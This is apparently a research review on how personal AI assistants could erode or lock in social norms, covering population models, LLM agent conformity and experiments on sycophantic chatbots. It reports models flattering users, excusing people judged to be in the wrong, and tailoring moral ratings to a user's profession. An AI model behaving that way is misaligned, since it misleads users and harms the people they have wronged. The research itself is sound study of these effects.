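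Jonker conjectures that AI redistributes the advantages people get from their social networks, and that it changes norms between people to fit their dealings with machines. He illustrates the first conjecture with financial trading. In the pits of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders dealt face to face and depended on reputation and reciprocity. Electronic trading lets people take part from anywhere, but they no longer know whom they are trading with. Jonker offers such cases as motivation for research and says he has not confirmed either conjecture.

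*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Voters and consumers can steer institutions deliberately, but institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems take over this work, governments have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. It also warns that institutions could drift away from human interests while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

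Something similar may hold in smaller groups. Volunteers who answer questions on an online forum have influence over its rules because the forum needs them to keep answering. If assistants answer the questions instead, the forum's owner can ignore the volunteers. But dependence is only one source of influence. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and many groups give a say to members who contribute little. The argument is a reason to expect pressure on shared norms, but how much depends on whether a group has other ways to hold its leaders to account.

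### Reasons why norms might survive

One reply is that users often value the norm, so an assistant that understands them will take this into account. In Bicchieri's formula, *k* is how much a person cares about the norm. When a user skips the work on the notes, each colleague loses 1, so her gain from skipping is 2 − *k*. If *k* is more than 2, a faithful assistant will tell her to contribute as long as the others do.

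Many people seem to care about more than their own earnings. In the public-goods games of *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and were still around 30 to 40 after ten rounds. They were similar whether the experimenters described a group as human or as including AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds a more self-interested reason to follow norms. It treats them as shared rules of thumb for solving coordination problems, so a user who departs from them may lose out herself, at least for a while.

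This reply is a good reason for assistants to learn about more than their users' costs. But a norm also depends on what people expect others to do. A user with a high *k* will still stop contributing if her assistant wrongly tells her that nobody else will. Selfish advice can also sway people who care about others. Møller and colleagues found that assistants that encouraged smaller contributions lowered contributions even among players whom a questionnaire had classed as cooperative.

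Assistants could also help groups to reach agreements and keep them. In the example of the notes, each assistant might commit its user to contributing only if everyone else commits too. The agreement then fails if anyone refuses, so a user who refuses gets 0 instead of 9, and is better off joining and getting 7. Even four colleagues could benefit from an agreement among themselves, since each would get 1 if the other six did nothing. A fine of more than 2 for skipping would also make contributing the better choice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites earlier research showing that groups can sustain shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences.

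The evidence on whether AI helps cooperation in practice is mixed. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites earlier work in which delegating to agents increased cooperation, but warns that delegation can make it harder for group members to follow what the others are doing and intend. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes from the literature that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation.

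In Møller and colleagues' game, assistants that encouraged larger contributions raised the number of successful rounds from 3.75 to between 4.20 and 4.29. The effect of this advice faded after the first few rounds, while the effect of selfish advice lasted. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the selfish assistants usually suggested giving two or three fewer tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested only about one more.

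Someone also has to set up bargaining and enforcement, and that work is itself a public good. An assistant that serves only its own user might advise her to leave the work to others.

### Norm erosion and endorsed change

Some norms should end. Suppose everyone in a team of ten answers messages at midnight because everyone else does, though each would rather sleep. This norm can have the same thresholds as a good one, and an assistant that persuades the right person to switch off her phone may end the practice for all ten. Jonker says that social alignment does not aim to preserve the status quo. The end of midnight replies would not count as norm erosion, because the members would endorse it.

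An assistant that learns from its user's choices can't tell from those choices alone which kind of change has taken place. The colleagues who gave up on the notes and those who stopped answering messages at midnight have all stopped complying, and none of them would start again alone. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to ask the members whether they would go back if everybody else did. The first group should say yes, because they would each get 7 instead of 0, and the second should say no.

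The drivers with automatic steering are harder to classify. They crashed less often and earned about $0.125 more per round than drivers who steered themselves, so they might well endorse the end of turn-taking. But they lost the chance to have someone give way to them, and drivers in the experiment were more satisfied with partners who gave way, regardless of how much they earned. They might also want turn-taking back if the steering failed.

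Timing also matters, because people who joined after a norm disappeared may not know what they are missing, and those who have relied on an assistant for years may have changed their standards along with their habits. Members may also disagree. If two people did most of the work on the notes under the old norm, the other eight may want it back while those two are glad it is gone. Whether the norm has eroded then depends on whose judgement counts, and a majority vote would let the eight who benefited from the others' work decide.

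## What do models of whole populations with personal assistants predict?

Experiments that last an hour or a week can't show how years with an assistant might change people's standards, and a mathematical model can show only what would follow from its assumptions. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (July 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant and examined how well people's values kept up with a changing society. Their main concern is value lock-in, a state in which people's values stop changing even though reasons or circumstances have changed.

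### How the model works

The model treats a person's values as a point in a space with many dimensions. It tracks three points for each user:

- **V**, the values she holds now
- **M**, her assistant's picture of those values
- **E**, the environment, meaning the values that would currently serve her best in her society and community

The environment moves. For example, punctuality may serve people better once a farming society has industrialised. At each step the assistant updates its picture of the user:

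new M = M + λ(V − M)

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. If λ is 0.1, the assistant closes a tenth of the gap at each step, so M is a running average of the user's past values in which recent ones count most. Four influences change the user's own values:

new V = V + exploration + w_soc(contacts' average V − V) + α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V)

Exploration is a small random change. The social term pulls the user towards the average of the people she knows, and the learning term pulls her towards the environment as she finds out what works. The α term, which is the assistant's influence, pulls her towards M, which is always slightly out of date.

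Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this use of the term is unusual and that α could be seen as a kind of AI influence. In their model, α is how strongly talking to the assistant holds a user to her earlier values. It does not affect how faithfully the assistant carries out her requests.

The standard simulation has 1,000 user-assistant pairs and runs for 10,000 steps. Values have 60 dimensions, of which 40 apply to the whole society and 20 to local communities. The environment moves by 0.002 per step, α and λ are both 0.1, and w_soc and w_learn are both 0.05.

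### How far users fall behind

Suppose the environment moves in a straight line at a constant speed v. The user and her assistant eventually move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. We can find the user's distance in three steps, leaving out exploration and social influence:

1. The assistant's picture moves by λ times its gap from the user. To keep pace it must move by v, so the gap is v/λ.
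2. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by α × v/λ at each step.
3. Learning moves her forward by w_learn times her lag. This must cancel the assistant's pull and still carry her forward by v, so w_learn × lag = v + αv/λ.

Rearranging gives:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w_learn) × v

The table uses the default value for every parameter except α. Its last column, derived from the same update rules, shows how quickly a user adapts if the environment jumps once and then stays fixed.

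| Assistant's influence (α) | Lag behind the environment | Lag in steps | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 80 |

The assistant multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ, where α is how strongly it influences its user and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. If α is 0.1 and the assistant updates completely at every step (λ = 1), the lag grows by 10%. With the default of 0.1 for both, the lag doubles. Tomašev and colleagues chose these defaults without estimating them from data, so the model gives the direction of the effect but not a realistic size.

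The formula also assumes that the environment moves in a straight line. In the simulations, each step has the same length but a random direction, so after 10,000 steps the environment is typically about 0.2 from where it started, compared with 20 on a straight path. Under the same update rules, again without exploration or social influence, a typical user is then about 0.006 behind with no assistant influence and 0.015 behind when α is 0.5. The assistant still slows her down, but much less than the formula implies. The formula is a better fit for steady change in one direction, such as the ageing of a population.

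Sudden changes in the environment produce the most dramatic results. In one simulation, the environment jumped by 1.5 at step 30 of 150. Users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but they prove that users in their model always recover eventually from a single shock. With the default learning rates, a user with α at 0.5 would have adjusted to about 63% of the jump by the end of the run, compared with 94% at 0.1. The model therefore predicts a long delay rather than lock-in in the strict sense.

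### The trust trap, sycophancy and institutions

Users in the model rely on their assistants more when the assistant's picture matches their values:

probability of use = exp(−5 × (gap between V and M)²)

When the environment changes steadily, this gap is v/λ for any α. With the defaults it is 0.02, which makes the probability of use 99.8%. A user who is 0.24 behind her society relies on her assistant as much as one who is 0.08 behind, because she judges the assistant by how well it matches her, and both she and the assistant are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

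Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the gap. The model represents sycophancy as a number s between 0 and 1 and multiplies the exponent by 1 − s. If the gap has grown to 0.5, a user relies on an honest assistant (s = 0) 29% of the time, but she relies 78% of the time on an assistant with s = 0.8.

The paper explains the trap by saying that trust leads to use and use leads to influence, but its equations include only the first link. To keep the model simple, α is the same for somebody who consults her assistant all day and somebody who rarely opens it. In the model, sycophancy therefore makes users delegate more to an out-of-date assistant but doesn't make their own values lag further.

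In an extension of the model, institutions also respond to what people value, so the environment depends on people's values as well as on outside pressures such as new technology. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, society without assistant influence changes at half the speed that outside pressure alone would produce. The fraction falls to a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when it is 0.5. Change slows because people's existing values keep institutions from changing as quickly, which gives people less reason to change.

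This kind of slowdown would be hard to detect. At α = 0.5, society's norms slow down too, so users end up only 0.034 behind them, compared with 0.24 when institutions ignore users. A survey comparing people's values with current norms would show little wrong, and so would Korinek and Balwit's group-level test.

### Why subcultures collapse

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that distinct communities may converge on an average that suits none of them. Personal assistants don't cause this in the basic model. The analysis assumes that each community's environment stays constant, which gives every assistant time to match its user. M then equals V, so the assistant's term, α(M − V), is zero.

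Social influence causes the collapse instead. Two groups that influence each other, with environments at +1 and −1, settle at plus and minus w_learn / (w_learn + 2w_soc). With both weights at 0.05, they settle at ±0.33, so the gap between the groups is two-thirds smaller than the gap between their environments. Choosing one's contacts prevents this. In simulations with ten local environments, users who regularly reconnected to the ten people with the most similar values stayed in separate clusters.

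The personal part of an assistant's influence slows change, but assistants make groups more alike if developers also give them a common set of values. If each assistant's picture moves as strongly towards a fixed point midway between the two groups as it does towards the user, the groups settle at ±0.5 with the default α and λ, even without contact with each other.

### What this means for shared norms

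The model therefore predicts that personal assistants will do more to preserve existing values than to weaken them, which would slow the erosion of norms. For example, if a team gradually stops keeping shared notes, an assistant that has learned how much its user cares about them would help keep her committed to the old standard.

However, the model leaves out most of the ways assistants might weaken a norm. It has no term for advice that saves the user effort but burdens her colleagues. The people in it also don't form expectations about what others will do, so it can't produce the chain of departures from a norm that occurs in a threshold model.

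The model also assumes that fitting the environment is good. If careful work on the notes is no longer rewarded, a colleague who keeps doing it is badly adapted by the model's definition, even if everyone would be better off with more people like her. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that attachment to past values could protect people when a society is moving in a harmful direction, such as towards weaker human rights.

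Their finding that any assistant influence lowers users' welfare also depends on how they define an assistant. M contains only the user's past values, so the assistant can never detect a change in society before she does. A real assistant might tell her about new circumstances and help her adapt faster.

### Do assistants pull people towards their own past?

The evidence so far suggests that a conversation with an AI can move people in the same direction. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the current city. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.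 Everyone then wrote their advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values.

Compared with reading the summary, the conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal values, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). It had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

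This looks more like the effect of a common set of values than a pull towards each user's past values. But the chatbots had no information about those past values, so the experiment doesn't test the α term directly. A direct test would need assistants with a long memory of their users. The effect also faded quickly, which suggests that any lasting effect would depend on repeated use.

Assistants can also create new preferences. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

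The model's link between personal fit and trust has weak support. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another used answers from a survey, and a third had no personal information. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, but personalisation made no difference to either trend. After the first session, people with the personalised versions were less inclined to take its advice. The formula could still hold for values, because knowing facts about a person is different from matching her values. But time spent with a chatbot seems to build trust without a close personal fit.

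Akbulut and colleagues also found that, after the five days, participants were more willing to accept that people might seek care or friendship from chatbots. This change in a social norm runs against the idea that assistants hold people to their old views. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the change came from using one.

### Models in which everyone uses the same AI

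Other population models replace the personal M with something that all users share, and predict convergence instead of delay. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that edit people's messages to one another. The researchers asked nine language models to improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edits tended to push opinions in a consistent direction, for example towards feminism and against atheism.

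Their model extends a standard one by Friedkin and Johnsen, in which people repeatedly average their starting opinion with the opinions of their contacts. The AI moves each opinion slightly towards its own neutral point before others see it. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, the population's average is 0.4 and the AI's neutral point is 0.7. If the AI moves each opinion a tenth of the way, a single round of editing raises the average by 0.03. But people respond to the edited opinions, and the AI then edits their responses. If everyone gives 30% weight to their starting opinion and all contacts influence each other equally, the average eventually rises by about 0.057. In simulations on real social networks, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from a single round of editing.

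Experiments with people support the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which gives this work a firmer basis than the DeepMind model. But that support doesn't cover the AI part, since people may discount posts they know an AI has edited.

In Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the shared system learns from its users as well as influencing them. Each user has some evidence of her own about a question, and also consults an AI that has averaged everybody's beliefs. She treats its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told it. The AI then learns from her more confident belief, and the group counts the same evidence again and again. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes stuck on a false belief if:

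number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Trust of 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, 100 users who share an assistant get stuck with it if trust in each direction is only slightly above 0.1. A single user with her own assistant gets stuck only if at least one of them trusts the other more than itself. The formula therefore implies that the danger they describe is much greater for a shared system, although they suggest that personalised AI would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

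Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in in a year of real conversations with ChatGPT models by measuring the variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also took a downward turn after each of three model updates. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

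### Societies of AI agents

Some researchers use language models to simulate the members of a society. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on one hundred pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats versus dogs. A typical group had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, one agent received a list of the other agents' opinions and replied with the opinion it supported.

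Two numbers described the agents' choices well. One is a bias h towards one opinion, and the other is a tendency β to follow the majority:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, and tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. If 45 of 50 agents support B, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only 6% of the time. A group that starts with a large majority for B can therefore stay with B for a very long time, even if it would have settled on A had it started evenly divided.

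De Marzo and colleagues found that this could happen for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with a small ChatGPT model. In one case, they added 35 agents that always supported the same side to a group of 50. The group switched to that side and stayed there after the researchers removed the extra agents.

They conclude that aligning each agent doesn't guarantee an aligned group. This matters for systems in which many AI agents work together, but "misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite opinion from the one it would reach if its opinions started evenly split, whether or not that opinion conflicts with human values. The groups also became misaligned only when there was an initial majority or outside pressure.

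The study is much weaker evidence about people. The agents had no memory, couldn't see their own previous opinion, and gave no reasons. They had no friends to please and nothing to lose by changing sides. People remember what they said before and may have to defend it, and they usually hear from a few contacts instead of seeing a list of everyone's views.

In 20 discussion groups from *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark that compares simulated discussions with real ones, disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 among people but by 0.33 among the agents playing them. In another test, agents converged much more strongly when their initial opinion and first post were removed from their memory. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory, so we should expect them to conform more than people would.

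The same problem affects Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion to test the DeepMind model's predictions on groups of language-model agents. The model's social term uses a simple averaging rule, and *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that some language models follow this kind of rule almost perfectly. A successful test might therefore confirm only that the equations describe language models.

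Groups that include real people are more informative. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents played a game in which pairs repeatedly described things to each other and the group developed shared ways of describing them. A few agents helped people agree on their own conventions. A larger share disrupted agreement, and when agents were more numerous still, the group agreed again, but on the agents' conventions. People at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, then gradually adopted them. People give up ways of describing things much more easily than they give up values, but the result suggests that the proportion of AI participants can matter as well as their influence on each person.

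### Governing how preferences change

To prevent lock-in, Tomašev and colleagues propose reducing an assistant's influence, α, when its user's values are far out of step with the environment, and restoring it once she has caught up. The assistant would also learn faster while she is adapting. In a simulated shock, these two changes together freed users whom a constant α of 0.8 had held near their old values. Reducing α alone wasn't enough, because the assistant still had an outdated picture of the user and pulled her back as α recovered.

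This is difficult to apply because the assistant must know how far the user is from the environment, which Tomašev and colleagues accept a real system would have to estimate from indirect signals. Even a perfect estimate would not settle the moral question, because the assistant would also reduce its influence on the user when society was changing for the worse.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) focuses instead on how a user's preferences change. It provides a mathematical framework in which an AI system's actions can alter the preferences a person uses to judge them. Suppose an assistant could coax someone who dislikes running into training for a race, and that she would come to love it. She would see the coaxing as a nuisance beforehand and a favour afterwards. The paper shows that in such cases existing alignment methods may reward questionable kinds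 of influence, such as making users easier to please.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that since AI systems will inevitably shape preferences, alignment should govern how they do so. The paper distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can change at different speeds and conflict with one another. In Kanwal and Tran's view, a person's values should develop in a way that is coherent, grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation. She should also endorse the changes on reflection and keep the power to choose when she is uncertain. These conditions allow an assistant to help someone change her mind, and they don't require her to adopt whatever her society currently rewards.

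But asking each person whether she endorses her new priorities could miss a loss to her group. Colleagues whose assistants had persuaded them to value free evenings over contributing to the shared notes might each endorse that choice, yet still want the notes back if everyone else contributed.

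## Does an assistant that sides with its user make people less willing to mend relations?

If an assistant's approval weakens norms, it should make people less willing to put things right after a conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). People who discussed a conflict with an agreeable chatbot were less willing to put things right than people whose chatbot criticised them. It is less clear how they compare with people who used no chatbot.

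### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first audited 11 language models available in 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They measured how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

| What the models responded to | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
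| Forum posts whose authors were judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

In the paper's headline figure, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That number appears to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points, with the missing human rate counted as zero. On requests for advice, models affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did.

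The human advice came mostly from highly rated Reddit comments, with a few answers from professional columnists. The forum posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers took the top comment as the verdict and kept only posts where it went against the poster, so the human rate is zero by design. The 51% is therefore how often models excused people the forum had condemned, and the reverse can't be measured from these posts.

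The advice figures also leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the user. These made up 79% of GPT-4o's replies and 68% of the human ones, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Counting all requests, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% and people did in 12%, though two of the 11 models did so less often than people. The models do favour the user, but how much depends on how one counts the neutral replies.

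One forum user found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top comment explained that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the user was not at fault, called the intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. The forum comment showed the user, and anyone else reading the thread, what other people expect. GPT-4o's answer gave the user no reason to carry the bags home next time.

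Models give some of these replies even when they can recognize that the user broke the norm. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' verdicts on forum posts as independent evaluators with their replies to the posters. The rate at which a model switched from "wrong" to "not wrong" when replying to the poster ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for a Llama model.

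### Three experiments on willingness to repair

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a randomly assigned reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions in the scenario. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

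In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they felt they were in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows the effect of the approving reply compared with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

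| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair was therefore about 28%, 21% and 10% lower with the approving reply. Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed author changed these effects, although participants trusted advice more when they thought it came from a person. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

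The approving chatbot may have had its effect partly by keeping attention on the user. In the live chats, it brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its messages, while the disapproving version brought it up much more often.

Participants nevertheless preferred the approving version. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. These results support the DeepMind population model's assumption that sycophancy makes people rely more on an assistant.

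### What the comparison leaves open

The experiments can't show whether the approving chatbot made people less willing to apologise or the disapproving one made them more willing, because they included neither a neutral chatbot nor a group without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain the lack of a neutral version by noting that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The approving version was at least realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations.

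It is also unclear how many participants owed anyone an apology. For the live experiment, the researchers chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may have been in the right, in which case their change of mind would not count as norm erosion.

The forum had judged the imagined conflicts, but its verdicts reflect the norms of one community. In one conflict, a wealthy relative gives a cousin's 14-year-old daughter a Cartier ring and a designer handbag, and the girl's mother is upset because she had spent less. Many families would see nothing in these gifts to apologise for.

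All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised, or whether friends and relatives changed the participants' minds.

In a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepts that the study's experiments show a causal effect but questions the human baseline. Meng points out that people flatter each other too, and that online comments may not capture how they talk in real life (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). For example, a friend might well have been kinder about the rubbish than a stranger on Reddit.

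In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reply that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose outsiders' judgements because many users treat AI as a neutral source, and the audit's result also held when the baseline was judgements from paid online workers. They leave open whether friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do. An outsider's view is particularly valuable for shared norms, because a friend's loyalty to the user may put the other party at a disadvantage.

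### Longer use and other comparisons

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some participants discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, while others had no chatbot. By the end, those with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people.

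The same team ran a separate experiment on conflicts with 1,099 people. After one conversation with an agreeable chatbot, participants blamed the other person in the conflict no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This weakens the idea that approval alone narrows people's view of a quarrel. The disapproving chatbot may have produced much of the difference in the *Science* study, although blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes.

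Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, criticise the *Science* study for lacking a comparison group that used no AI. In their experiment, 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, including sharing money with another person and contributing to a public good. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some chatted with an AI before deciding and others decided without one.

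The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Instructing the AI to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learned something from the advice and allowed for the flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had expected AI advice to drive choices apart.

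These were real choices with a proper control group, so they are good evidence that a biased adviser need not make people more extreme. But people dividing money with a stranger may find it easier to listen to the other side than people who have just been accused of hurting a friend. A better test would be to give people in a real conflict an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one or none, and ask the other party a month later whether they had received an apology.

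Warning users that a chatbot tends to agree with them seems to do little to reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live-conflict design with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the approving chatbot. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but did not detectably make them more willing to repair the relationship or less convinced that they were in the right.

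### Why user ratings reward agreement

If most raters prefer agreeable answers, RLHF will make a model more agreeable with everybody, including users who would rather hear criticism. The person owed an apology doesn't rate the answer, so the ratings don't reflect the harm to that person. Users also tend to rate answers before they know how the quarrel will turn out.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep assistants that side with their users, because users come back to an assistant that agrees with them. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

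This demand seems to have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. Users may want only a certain amount of agreement, in which case the market would keep sycophancy near its current level.

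Most of the sycophancy may not come from ratings, either. Meng calls it "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) checked this by testing three small open models after each stage of training. On a test of social sycophancy that includes r/AmITheAsshole posts, one model, OLMo 3, scored 52.9% after learning to predict text, 83.9% after training on example answers and 87.9% after training on preferences. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

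This shows that a model can become sycophantic before it learns from any ratings, so some of the responsibility shifts from users to the developers who choose the example answers. It doesn't show that ratings are harmless, because these models were trained with public recipes, and a company that trains on feedback from millions of its own users could get a different result. Preference training also did little to remove the existing sycophancy.

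Developers could instead train a model to endorse users about as often as people do, as *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) does. This would bring a group's judgement into training, but someone would still have to choose the group.

### Are the newest models better?

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in multi-turn conversations and scored them for coldness as well as sycophancy. With an ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 was too sycophantic in 26.2% of conversations, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%, the highest. Five of the eight models were too sycophantic in roughly half of their conversations or more. These rates can't be compared with those in the 2025 audit because the tests differ, but they show that the problem persists.

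Instructing models to put accuracy first made them much less sycophantic but also colder. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its rate for coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate for sycophancy fell to 7.4%, but its rate for coldness rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Developers can evidently reduce sycophancy a great deal, but users who find a model cold may go elsewhere for approval.

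Results can also depend on how people access a model, and an audit of one access mode may not apply to another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chat apps with the programming interfaces that researchers often use.

### Moral ratings that depend on the user's job

An assistant can also adapt its moral judgements to a user who has expressed no moral opinion. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) held 12,000 short conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each, the user mentioned one of 20 professions and talked about ordinary work for four messages. The user then asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how wrong a single act was, such as cheating or breaking a promise.

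The profession affected the ratings of all ten acts in both models. It accounted for 73% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of deception and 61% in Gemini's. Gemini's ratings of killing stayed close to 100 for every profession. GPT-4.1 mini's average ratings of breaking the law differed by 36 points between the most lenient and the harshest profession.

The shifts often matched what one might expect people in each job to think. GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating most harshly when responding to casino pit bosses, who have to catch cheats. Debt collectors and repossession agents received harsher ratings of law-breaking than average, and community organisers received much milder ones.

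Some of this variation may be reasonable, since people in different roles have different duties. The study also had no baseline user without a profession, because the models inferred one in trial runs. And the models gave ratings on a scale rather than advice, so larger models giving full answers might behave differently. But for a norm to be shared, people on both sides of a dispute need to hear roughly the same standard. If a repossession agent and a community organiser quarrelled over whether to defy a court order, each could consult the same model and come away more certain that the other was being unreasonable.

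## Do personal assistants split people apart or make them more alike?

If the repossession agent and the community organiser each hear from their assistant that they are right, it has pushed them further apart. But because they are talking to the same model, they may also both pick up its phrasing and its opinions on subjects outside their quarrel. Some writers on AI predict fragmentation, in which each user ends up with a separate picture of the world. Others predict homogenisation, a loss of difference between people or groups in what they say, think or make.

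### How to tell the two apart

The fear of fragmentation is older than chatbots. In the 2010s Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the isolation that personalised search results and news feeds might cause. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) note in *Generative Echo Chamber?* that later researchers disputed how common such bubbles were.

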